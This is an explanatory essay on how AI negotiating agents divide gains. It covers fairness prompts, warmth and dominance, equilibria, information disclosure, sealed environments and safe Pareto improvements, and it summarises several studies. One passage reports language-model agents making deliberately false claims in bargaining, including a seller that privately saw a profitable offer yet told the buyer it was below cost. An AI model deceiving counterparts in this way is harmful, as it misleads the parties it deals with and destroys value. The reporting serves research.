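An aggressive agent is a poor substitute for a payoff-maximising one in this game. Suppose two thirds of the traffic is self-driving, and the self-driving side moves first in every round. In round five, the human-driven side can get a third of the road by letting the software decide, so the first mover has to leave it a third. In round four, the human-driven side would accept 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 rather than wait. By the same reasoning, it would accept 0.22 in round one. A payoff-maximising first mover therefore claims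 0.78 immediately, and the other side claims the remaining 0.22.

Two payoff-maximisers would therefore always agree in the first round and use the whole road, whatever the traffic. Whoever moved first would get a much larger share, but no value would be lost. By that standard, the aggressive pairs' failures were mistakes.

The game also lacks the private information that makes agreement difficult in theory. The agents hid their targets, but both knew the densities, so both knew exactly what each side would get without a deal. Fair agents did much better than aggressive ones at a problem that self-interested agents should have been able to solve completely.

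Failures to agree also lost fairly little value. After five rounds, the software's division was worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of its original value, but it used the whole road. Counting both agreements and failures, the aggressive pairs kept about 75% of the road's full value on average, so fair pairs could have kept at most 25 percentage points more, although their agreement rate was 67 points higher. Fair pairs still seem likely to have kept more total value than aggressive pairs. To do so, their deals had to use more than about 76% of the road on average, and nearly three quarters of them used more than 80%.

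If failure had left both sides with nothing, aggressive pairs would have preserved only about 30% of the value. Fairness would have looked far more important, although the harsher penalty might have made aggressive agents concede sooner. Zhou and colleagues used only one small model and three trials per condition, so the exact rates may not hold for stronger models.

### Fairness confused with softness

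The fair prompt also described its side as "generally less aggressive in bargaining," so it changed the agent's manner as well as its goal. Either change could explain the rise in agreement.

In principle, an agent can be fair without being willing to concede. Such an agent would claim a share of the road exactly equal to its side's share of the traffic and refuse to change that claim. Two such agents would agree in the first round every time and use the whole road, because both could see the traffic densities. In the experiments, pairs of fair agents left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed in 27% of their agreements. Neither side gains from unclaimed road, so these agents probably conceded more than fairness required.

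A self-interested agent can also be flexible. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, models told to maximise their own gain closed about 94% of worthwhile deals, even though they didn't know each other's limits. That is much closer to the fair drivers' 99% than to the aggressive drivers' 32%. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but the large difference in the driving experiment probably reflects the harm done by aggression more than the benefit of fairness.

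*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) measured manner more directly, through a negotiation competition at MIT. People wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini and bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job. GPT-4.5 then scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and attention to one's own interests).

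Warm agents reached more deals in all three settings. In the rental and job negotiations, where the parties could create value by trading concessions across several issues, warm agents also earned more points overall and created more joint value. Among only the negotiations that ended in a deal, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones and that warmth had no significant effect on joint value.

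Warm agents reached deals more often but got a smaller share of them. Whether warmth benefits an agent overall therefore depends on how many deals would fail without it.

Dominance had roughly the opposite effects. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, dominant agents earned more points but created less value with their partners. In the early analysis of about 120,000 negotiations, dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate. The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, and *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh's article from MIT's business school, reports that aggressive agents caused impasses more often.

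These are correlations between prompts and results, and the people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. A warm agent also isn't necessarily fair, since it can still ask for 80% of the gain. Vaccaro and colleagues treat warmth and dominance as separate qualities, so the same agent can be courteous while holding firm on price.

The agent with the best overall result had a prompt instructing it to work out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the competition. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming value and the 97th for its partners' satisfaction. This is weak evidence because it comes from one prompt, but it suggests that careful preparation can bring more and better deals without the agent giving up its own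 share.

According to Walsh, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, thinks warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however coldly the other behaves. A supplier that depends on one large customer would be in this position. A fair division would also change the outcome most in such cases.

### Generous agents among tougher ones

An agent's owner cares how it performs against the partners it will actually meet. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues therefore treated the choice of model as a move in a game. They had language models negotiate how to divide items, and each side's values and no-deal payoff were private. They estimated what each model earns against each of the others, then looked for equilibria, which are mixtures of models where no owner would gain by switching.

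This method gives each model a regret score, which is how much less it earns against an equilibrium mixture than the best available model would. The most generous model also had the lowest regret, but a rigid strategy could exploit the models that accommodated their partners.

These two findings are compatible, as a small invented example shows. The payoffs are for the owner of the model in the row.

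| | Partner is generous | Partner is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 5 | 3.5 |
| **Rigid** | 6 | 2 |

A rigid agent earns more than a generous one if everyone else is generous, but less if everyone else is rigid, because two rigid agents miss most of their deals. In equilibrium, 60% of agents are generous and 40% are rigid, and both types earn 4.4 on average. A generous agent has no regret in this population, since switching would not help its owner, but it gets only 3.5 with each rigid partner, while the partner gets 6.

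Everyone would earn 5 if all the agents were generous, but that arrangement is no more stable than mutual flexibility was in the concert game. A fair or generous agent can therefore be a reasonable choice for one company without making the market efficient.

An agent can also lose out to a more capable partner. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* tests more than 30 models in over 5,000 games about allocating items, bargaining over treaties and agreeing on a shared budget. More capable models raised joint efficiency but also took more from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. Differences in capability mattered less in treaty bargaining than in the other two games.

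Better models could therefore prevent many of the missed deals while making the division of the gain worse. Joint surplus would reflect only the improvement, as it would for the honest seller that faced a strategic buyer.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents

A comparison using agents that compute their offers comes closer to testing payoff-maximising play. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players took turns proposing trades, three each, and the other two could accept or refuse. People received their gains in cash.

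The researchers had 216 people play the games, then repeated them with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and specially written Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent starts by assigning a probability to every set of values the other players might have. After each acceptance or refusal, it discards the sets that don't fit that response. It proposes whichever trade has the highest expected gain for itself and accepts any trade that leaves it better off, however small its share.

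| Players | Share of the largest possible joint gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The ranges cover games with two, three and four colours. The benchmark is the largest total gain that leaves nobody worse off. No group could expect to reach it when values are private.

The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused their proposals. The Bayesian agents still did best as a group. A refusal in this game only uses up a turn, and agents learn something about the other players' values from it. Counting refused proposals as failures would have ranked the most productive agents as the worst bargainers.

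People mostly proposed trades that looked balanced, with about as many chips offered as requested. GPT-4o made more generous offers that sometimes left it worse off, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. The two styles produced nearly the same total gain in the three-colour game, where GPT-4o reached 62% of the possible gain and people reached 59%. Because the models were generous, they often gave away chips early and could not make better trades that came up later.

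Swapping equal numbers of chips is a fairness heuristic that can block good trades. Suppose two players both value a green chip at $0.50, but one values a blue chip at $0.60 and the other values it at $0.90. The first player would refuse to swap a blue chip for a green one because it would lose $0.10. Trading two of its blue chips for three green ones would split the gain equally, at $0.30 each, but finding that trade requires some idea of what the chips are worth to the other player.

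When Qian and colleagues asked human participants how they had played, 112 responses mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration. Neither strategy correlated with how well people did, so there is no sign here that being fair-minded helped or hurt players' results, though people may not describe their own play accurately.

This experiment favours payoff-maximising play because every group contained only one type of player, so greedy Bayesian proposers always faced partners that would accept any gain. They would probably have earned less against people who refuse unfair offers. The game also suits an agent that knows in advance how values are distributed, which a negotiating agent in a real market would have to guess. The language models dated from 2024, so their performance is a poor guide to what current models can do.

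### Equal splits that waste value

Equal division causes a different kind of loss when the parties need different things. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had two agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a common pool. Each agent earned points by completing private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. The agents could send up to five messages each before placing their orders at the same time. If their combined orders for any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing that round.

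An even split can be a bad choice in such a game. Suppose the pool contains six units of wood, one agent's project needs four, and the other's needs two. With three units each, the first agent can't complete its project and the second has a unit it doesn't need. Splitting the wood four to two lets both finish.

Yao and colleagues ran 720 games of four rounds each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. The agents requested equal amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. The researchers call this "perfunctory fairness," because the agents chose a division that looked acceptable instead of finding out what each side needed. Claude split the resource equally most often, in 15.9% of rounds, and GPT-5 mini least often, in 10.7%.

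The harm done by splitting equally is easy to exaggerate. Across all pairs of models and levels of conflict, an average of about 48% of rounds fell short of the best joint result, so equal splits were no more likely to be wasteful than the other divisions the agents chose. Wasteful equal splits made up only 6.1% of rounds, while in 15.7% of rounds the agents ordered more than the pool contained.

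When GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see each other's projects, wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% to 1.7% of rounds and total earnings rose somewhat. But they found the best joint result in 50.0% of rounds, down from 52.9%. They also more often settled on an early plan and kept it even when a better one was available.

A fairness rule based on taking turns would have suited this game better. Yao and colleagues designed the scenarios so that the best joint result could equally favour either agent. Agents that took turns being favoured could have had the largest total in each round and equal earnings over the whole game. But in games that repeated the same scenario, the agent with the higher reward changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and the agents alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of cases.

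This suggests that what agents divide equally matters more than whether they care about fairness. Equal amounts of wood, equal numbers of chips and equal earnings over time are all fair in some sense. Agents need almost no information to divide wood or chips equally, which is convenient when values are private, but doing so can rule out the trades that create the most value. Equal earnings avoid that loss, but the agents must know enough about each other's payoffs to recognise the best plan, and trust each other to keep taking turns.

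### Whether instructions or the model matter more

A company that wants a fair agent can instruct it to be fair or choose a model that tends to bargain fairly. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) offers some evidence on which has more effect. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about their reading tastes. A Claude agent then negotiated for a book that person would enjoy. Anthropic later re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

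Instructions had large effects in other experiments. The driving agents all ran on the same model, and changing their prompts raised the agreement rate from 32% to 99%. The agents in the MIT competition also shared a model, and differences in their prompts were associated with clear differences in deals and shares. Whether instructions or models matter more probably depends on how much the instructions differ and how much the models differ. Telling an agent to take as much as possible at another's expense is an extreme instruction, and a comparison between two ordinary bargaining styles might show a much smaller effect.

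If an experiment runs a fair agent on one model and a selfish agent on another, a difference in their results could reflect the models' abilities rather than the agents' fairness. If an owner buys a "fair" negotiating agent, its results may also come mostly from the underlying model.

Project Swap also found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. Neither fairness nor self-interest can remove that loss. Each person had ranked ten books, and after the short chat an agent ordered 61% of the pairs of books correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

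These agents had to guess their own side's values as well as the other side's. If an agent believes a book is worth $10 to the person it represents when it is worth only $4, it may pay $6 and report an even split of a gain that doesn't exist. A more selfish agent with the same mistaken belief might pay less but would still be bargaining for the wrong book.

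## Disclosing private information

Instead of relying on the fairness rules discussed so far, which leave the private information in place, agents could disclose it. If agents could see each other's limits, a seller would not price out a buyer by mistake, and a responder could check whether an offer was really an equal split. But an agent has a reason to misstate its limit, so disclosure helps only if the other side can believe it.

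### Claims and proof

Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that a speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. Such claims could not prevent war in Fearon's model, because bluffers could make them too. Language models also make such claims. The misleading statements about prices in *Used Car Salesbots?* are one example. Liang and Xu also found buyers that described a contract as barely viable in their messages, while their private reasoning showed a large gain.

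*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation in which the seller made a false claim about its cost and no deal followed. The item cost the seller 22.4 and was worth 26.6 to the buyer. The buyer, GPT-5.1, offered 25. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, noted privately that this would earn it 2.6, but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. In its reasoning, the buyer then estimated the cost at somewhat above 25, and it made a last offer of 26. The seller refused that too, and both got nothing.

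A claim that the other side can verify works differently. Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize of 100 in proportion to A's estimate of each side's chance of winning a war. Fighting would cost each of them 15. B is equally likely to be weak, medium or strong. Only B knows which, but it can let A's inspectors verify its strength.

| B's strength | B's chance of winning | Value of war to B | B's share if it proves its strength |
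|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| Medium | 40% | 25 | 40 |
| Strong | 60% | 45 | 60 |

If B never admits inspectors, A puts B's chance of winning at the average, 40%, and offers 40. A strong B expects 45 from war, so it fights. War therefore breaks out a third of the time and wastes 30 each time.

Once inspection is possible, a strong B uses it and gets 60. A then knows that a silent B is weak or medium and offers it only 30. A medium B can do better by proving its strength, which gets it 40. Only the weak B then stays silent, so A offers a silent B 20, and there is no war. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. The weak B was better off without inspectors, when it got 40, but it cannot stop the stronger types from proving their strength.

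### Who gains from proof

This result depends on what A does with the information. Suppose A makes one final offer instead of dividing the prize by the odds. Without inspections, its best offer is 25, which a weak or medium B accepts and a strong B rejects. With inspections, A can offer each type exactly what war is worth to it: 5, 25 or 45. This again prevents war, but A's average payoff rises from 58.3 to 75, while a weak B loses 20 and the other two types gain nothing. A strong B will refuse inspection and fight if being inspected lowers its payoff even slightly.

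*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) considers a buyer that can either prove its exact value to a seller that sets the price or stay silent. It shows that no type of buyer ever gains from this ability, and that in some equilibria the seller takes the whole surplus. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in a broader class of games, a party with evidence can be worse off than if it had none.

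Proving part of one's private information can help both sides. Suppose a good costs the seller nothing and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without disclosure, the seller charges 1/2 and half of all buyers refuse. Ali and colleagues sort buyers into ranges. Buyers with values above 1/2 prove only that their value is above 1/2, and the seller still charges them 1/2. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2 prove that their value lies in that range, and the seller's best price for them is 1/4. The ranges continue downwards in the same way. Every buyer now buys, and none pays more than before. The buyer's average gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, and the seller's from 1/4 to 1/3.

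Ali and colleagues find that when sellers with different products compete for a buyer, even all-or-nothing proof can benefit every type of buyer, because a buyer that is nearly indifferent between two sellers can prove this and make them compete harder.

### When unravelling stops

A party that could prove its strength may not do so if proof costs too much. Suppose an inspection costs B 12 in the earlier case where A divides the prize by the odds. A strong B still pays for it, because 60 − 12 = 48 is better than the 45 it would get by fighting. A medium B would be left with 28, so it may prefer to stay silent with the weak B and take 30. If an inspection costs more than 15, even a strong B would rather fight. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows more generally that full disclosure remains an equilibrium unless proof costs so much that some parties would do better to pass for the worst type.

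Unravelling also weakens when A doesn't know whether B could prove its strength. Suppose half of the Bs at each strength cannot. Some silent Bs are then strong, and A's estimate of a silent B's chance of winning settles at 35%. A weak B that could prove its strength stays silent and gets 35 instead of 20. A strong B without proof rejects 35 and fights, so war breaks out a sixth of the time.

Disclosure is harder when proving one thing also reveals another. Suppose B has a weak point at one of two sites, and inspectors who verify its strength would also learn which one. Without that information, A would not attack, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong site than it would gain by hitting the right one. Once A knows the site, it attacks and B loses 20. A strong B that proves its strength therefore ends up with 60 − 20 = 40, less than it expects from war, so it discloses nothing and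 fights.

### Disclosing only to a committed counterpart

This example is adapted from *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023). In the original, A makes a single final offer, so a strong B gains nothing from proving its strength, and any loss from an attack is enough to keep it silent. An earlier version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), points out that ordinary unravelling would work again if B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. But an AI agent may be able to prove its strength only by sharing its source code or all the parameters of a neural network, which may also expose information that others can exploit.

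The proposed solution is to make each side's disclosure depend on the other's commitments. Each side hands its decisions to a program that can read the other side's program. B's program reveals B's strength and weak point only if A's program is committed to offering B a share equal to B's true chance of winning and to not exploiting the weak point. Otherwise, B's program reveals nothing and B goes to war. Under this arrangement, a strong B can safely disclose and get 60.

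DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such programs, a set of payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when two conditions hold. Some combination of actions must produce those payoffs, and each player, whatever its private information, must expect at least as much as it could get if the others punished it without revealing their own private information. A player that knew this information might be able to avoid the punishment.

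The theorem allows efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out. When programs can verify each side's limit, neither side can lie about it, so neither needs a reward for honesty. The buyer with a value of 0.60 and the seller with a cost of 0.40, who failed to trade in the double auction, could trade at 0.50. They could also trade at 0.41 or 0.59, because programs can enforce any of these prices. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that agents would still have to coordinate on one outcome when several are arguably fair.

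The theorem assumes that a program can read the other agent's program and that the code it reads controls that agent. Reading the code may also reveal private information before any agent has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private data. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on information the other agent's program withheld.

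Agents from different developers would have a harder time, because a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters and another company's agent may be unable to recognise them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and lead to incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI system or human institution has the transparency their theorem needs, and describe that transparency as an ideal standard.

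Some private information would stay hidden even if an agent could be inspected perfectly. A buyer's owner can tell its agent that an item is worth $60 when it is really worth $80, and anyone who inspects the agent will then find $60. A seller can prove its costs with invoices, but often no record shows how much a buyer values an item.

### Sealed negotiations

Secure hardware offers a more practical version of conditional disclosure. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that keeps its contents secret from the computer's owner and can certify which program it is running. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply it to an inventor who must explain an idea to sell it, but fears that the investor will then use the idea without paying. They propose that the two sides' agents examine the idea and bargain inside this environment, which deletes everything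 if they don't reach a deal. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that people cannot offer to forget what they learn if a deal fails, because they cannot choose to forget.

In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the inventor discloses everything unless the idea is valuable enough to make breaking the security worthwhile. If the idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it, the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. Stephenson and colleagues assume this division rather than deriving it from the disclosure. Their agents use the Nash bargaining solution, which splits the gain of 60 equally.

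Agents also have to recognise when they are in a secure environment. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten models answer an investor's questions about inventions, and another model scored their disclosure on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.30 when the models were told in the prompt that the environment was not secure and 0.45 when they were told it was. Adding a certificate that passed verification raised the score only to 0.47, while one that failed lowered it to 0.09.

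Models varied widely. A valid certificate raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's by 0.53. The certificates and the secure environment were simulated, so the experiment tests only how models react to evidence of security. It suggests that many models would withhold information in a secure environment and some would disclose more because of an unsupported claim of security.

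### What language models do with exact information

Erdogan and colleagues tested what happens after disclosure. Their software put true facts about the other side into the agents' prompts, so no agent had to decide whether to disclose or what to believe about those facts. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI negotiated, mostly with copies of themselves, under instructions to maximise their own gain. Each game had three levels of disclosure, and at the lowest level agents knew only their own values or costs.

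| Game | Coarse disclosure adds | Full disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Trading two goods | Which good the other side values more | The other side's exact values |
| Bargaining over one price | That a profitable price exists | The other side's exact limit |
| Double auction with three buyers and three sellers | The order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs | All exact values and costs |

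The next table shows how scores changed when disclosure went from coarse to full. Trade and auction scores are percentages of the largest possible total gain. Where Erdogan and colleagues do not state exact scores, the table shows only the direction of change, "higher" or "lower".

| Model | Trade | Bargaining, six messages | Double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% → 90.8% | 0.71 → 0.83 | Lower |
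| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% → 88.4% | 0.77 → 0.57 | 98.9% → 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lower | Higher | 94.6% → 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% → 85.6% | Higher | 93.6% → 92.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Lower | 0.71 → 0.17 | 97.4% → 62.1% |

The bargaining score measures equality as well as agreement. If the seller gets a fraction s of the surplus, the score is 4s(1 − s). An even split scores 1, a 95/5 split scores 0.19 and no deal scores 0. With full disclosure, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but its score fell sharply because the deals became very unequal. Any agreed price in this game realises the whole surplus, so full disclosure still eliminated Grok 4.7's bargaining failures.

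Theory predicts that inequality for payoff-maximising agents. The agent that starts sends the first, third and fifth messages, and the other can only accept or reject in the sixth. The starting agent can therefore make the final offer, and if it knows both limits, it can demand almost everything. Grok 4.7 sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

GPT-6 Sol divided the surplus much more evenly when the other side had time to make counteroffers. When Erdogan and colleagues allowed only one offer and one reply, its agreements under full disclosure scored just 0.06 on average. Its more even deals therefore do not show that it had a firm standard of fairness.

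Exact information helped most when there was little to gain from a deal. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with one another, and full disclosure raised every pair's score when the surplus was 15 or less. The range of acceptable prices is then narrow, and agents that don't know each other's limits can easily miss it, as the seller with a cost of 22.4 and its buyer did. When the surplus was above 35, every pair that included GPT-5.1 scored lower with full disclosure.

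The auctions produced bargaining failures. Each agent submitted one price in a single round, without seeing the others'. The software matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and applied the usual midpoint rule to each pair. Full disclosure reduced the total gain for nine of the ten models.

The matching worked well enough that Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would have realised more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded. With full disclosure, however, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in every model, and buyers bid further below their values in every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Suppose a buyer's value is 80 and a seller's cost is 20. If both know this and each tries to get two thirds of the surplus, the buyer bids 40, the seller asks 60, and they don't trade. An agent that doesn't know the other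 side's limit has more reason to bid or ask close to its own.

Erdogan and colleagues argue that exact information helps agents both find valuable deals and work out how much they can demand. The trading game shows both effects. With full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol more often replied to an offer with one that raised its own gain but lowered the total. In markets that gave the second agent more room to do this, it made 1.50 such counteroffers per negotiation with full disclosure, compared with 0.63 with coarse disclosure. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the possible total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5%.

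Claude Sonnet 5 started from a much lower score with coarse disclosure, and both of its agents gained more with exact values. With ten goods to trade instead of two, good deals were harder to find, and full disclosure raised the total gain for nine of the ten models.

Who receives the information also matters. In another test, a third copy of the model received the exact values and instructions to maximise the total gain. It then proposed a trade that both agents could accept or refuse. Its proposals came close to the largest possible total gain, whereas agents that negotiated directly did better with coarse disclosure than with full disclosure.

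The size of these effects is uncertain. Each bargaining average covers 30 negotiations and each auction average covers 30 markets, and the researchers did not measure how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same case again. All the models used low reasoning effort. The auction result also held when agents faced a different model instead of a copy of themselves. In all six such pairings, full disclosure reduced the share of the possible gain that was realised, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points.

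### Whether agents still need a rule for dividing the gain

Disclosure can prevent bargaining failure without a fairness rule when one side can make a final offer. Grok 4.7's agents always agreed, and state A avoided war by offering each type of B exactly what war was worth to that type. But the side that expects to receive such an offer gains little or nothing from disclosing, so it may refuse to disclose if it has a choice.

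When neither side can dictate terms, there are still many equilibrium prices even if the agents have exact information. In the auction example, if both agents followed the split-the-difference rule, they would name 50 and trade. Verified limits would also fix the rule's main weakness, because a strategic buyer could no longer exploit an honest seller by understating how much it values the item. The agents would still need to follow the same rule. In the concert game, the utilitarian and the egalitarian knew all the payoffs and still went to different concerts.

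Getting a side to disclose its private information can also require a rule for dividing the gain. If A can make a final offer and inspection slightly lowers B's payoff, a strong B refuses inspection, and A's best offer earns it 58.3 on average. If A commits in advance to divide the prize by the verified odds, B discloses and A gets 60 on average. A would rather promise a strong B 50 than 60, since 50 is still more than the 45 B expects from war. The two sides therefore still have to bargain over the promise, even if inspectors can verify everything else.

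## Reducing the cost of failed bargaining without agreeing on fairness

Two agents who know each other's payoffs exactly can still demand more in total than there is to share. Some researchers therefore assume that bargaining will sometimes fail, and try to make the failures less harmful instead of looking for a division that every agent would accept.

Suppose two AI agents, Alice and Bob, are dividing 100, and each can demand either 60 or 40. If both demand 60, both get nothing. Otherwise, each gets what it demanded, so two demands of 40 leave 20 unclaimed. Neither agent has private information, and each would like to demand 60 while the other demands 40.

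### Clashes between agents that hide nothing

People in this position have to guess what the other side will do. AI agents might do better, because they could read and respond to each other's plans. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes agents that choose programs, which are commitments that can depend on the other agent's program. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove the other program would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. The model assumes that commitments are fully credible and that nobody has private information, which removes two of Fearon's three reasons for war.

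Demands can still clash. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing its own, but Alice has a reason to demand 60 from any agent that looks first, because such an agent probably intends to adapt. If Bob looks, it is sure of a deal but gets only 40. Committing to 60 without looking gets Bob more on average, as long as the chance that Alice also demands 60 is below one third. DiGiovanni notes that an agent may even cut off its own source of information to show that the other side's early commitments cannot influence it. This is risky because the other side may do the same.

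Bob could instead choose a program that demands 60 but falls back to 40 if the demands clash. Alice's best reply is to demand 60 every time. In its current research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a reason to doubt that agents would promise to withdraw incompatible demands.

A third hope is that capable agents will reason alike and know it, but sharing a theory of rational choice doesn't guarantee this. Agents can still notice different evidence or describe the situation differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* adds that two systems may start with different beliefs because of random details of their training, and that experience may not correct those beliefs. Two agents who knew they reasoned identically would both demand 40 here, since that is better for each than both demanding 60. Because of such differences, Alice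 and Bob may instead both demand 60, each expecting the other to demand 40.

### What "unfair" explains

A good explanation of why Bob holds out would include how Bob thinks Alice will respond to each policy, and which policy Bob therefore expects to do best. DiGiovanni objects that saying Bob wants to avoid being exploited, or to punish an unfair demand, does not explain why Bob would expect to gain by holding out. Thinking in terms of exploitation might also suggest that Bob should ignore every offer to make conflict less destructive, because responding to Alice at all seems weak, even if accepting would leave Bob no worse off.

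Some fairness rules pass this test. Probabilistic refusal does, as long as the proposer knows the policy and can change its offer.

The best reply to DiGiovanni is that a fairness rule may summarise consequences that an agent has learned but cannot state. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents could develop a commitment to refuse unfair offers because it protects them during training, or could copy it from people. They might then refuse even when refusing brings no benefit, which a forecast based only on incentives would miss. Current models do use ideas about fairness, as GPT-5.2 did in Liang and Xu's supply-contract experiments.

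DiGiovanni accepts that the habits of people and current models are some evidence about future agents, but finds it hard to say how strong that evidence is. For agents already in use, observed behaviour seems a better guide than calculating what they ought to do. The criticism matters more for future agents that can examine and rewrite their own commitments.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country lets a commission of experts decide whether to demand the desert, and cannot predict its decision. The table shows the payoffs when both countries have armies, with Aliceland's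 payoff listed first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, two demands would give each country 1 instead of −3, and the other payoffs would stay the same. But neither country will disarm alone, because an armed neighbour could invade it. The safe Pareto improvement works as follows:

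1. Each country tells its commission not to raise an army, on condition that the other country gives the same instructions.
2. Each also tells its commission to treat two unarmed demands as if they were as bad as war, with a payoff of −3.
3. The commissions now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices as before.
4. If both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country really gets 1.

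This assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The countries do not have to estimate the risk of war. If each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions behave in some other way, the change still leaves neither country worse off.

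The second instruction is meant to stop the commissions from becoming more aggressive. To see what can happen without it, suppose Alice and Bob each demand 60 or 40 with equal chance. Alice's four equally likely payoffs are 0, 60, 40 and 40, so its expected payoff is 35, and so is Bob's. Now suppose an arrangement gives each of them 30 instead of 0 when both demand 60.

| Behaviour | Each expects if a clash gives 0 | Each expects if a clash gives 30 |
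|---|---|---|
| Both demand 60 half the time | 35 | 42.5 |
| Both always demand 60 | 0 | 30 |

If their demands stay the same, both gain 7.5. But the arrangement makes high demands more attractive. Against an agent that demands 60 half the time, demanding 60 used to earn 30 on average and now earns 45, while demanding 40 always earns 40. If both agents respond by always demanding 60, each gets 30, less than the 35 they started with.

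They might not stay there, since either could get 40 by backing down. But in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each demands 60 a third of the time without the arrangement and two thirds of the time with it. Each expects 40 in both cases, so the more frequent demands for 60 cancel the whole benefit of the arrangement.

The improvement is therefore safe only if the agents choose their demands as though a clash still gave them nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two versions of this condition. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the arrangement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60 from everyone only because it expects most counterparts to join, and would otherwise demand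 50, meets the first condition but not the second. The Center has not settled which condition counterparts would insist on. Either would be hard to check because it concerns what an agent would have done in other circumstances.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose a way to avoid waste while keeping a clash just as bad for the agents. Alice and Bob would promise always to produce the full 100 but pay an outside investor whatever their demands would have wasted. The investor gets 100 after a clash and 20 after two demands of 40. If the investor thinks all four combinations of demands are equally likely, the right to these payments is worth 25 + 5 = 30. Alice and Bob sell it in advance, receiving 15 each. A clash still earns them nothing beyond that 15, so they have no new reason to demand 60. Each now expects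 50 instead of 35.

The sale works only if the agents have not already committed to their demands, the investor cannot influence the agents, the price does not change what they expect of each other, and the payoffs can be exchanged for money.

### Surrogate goals

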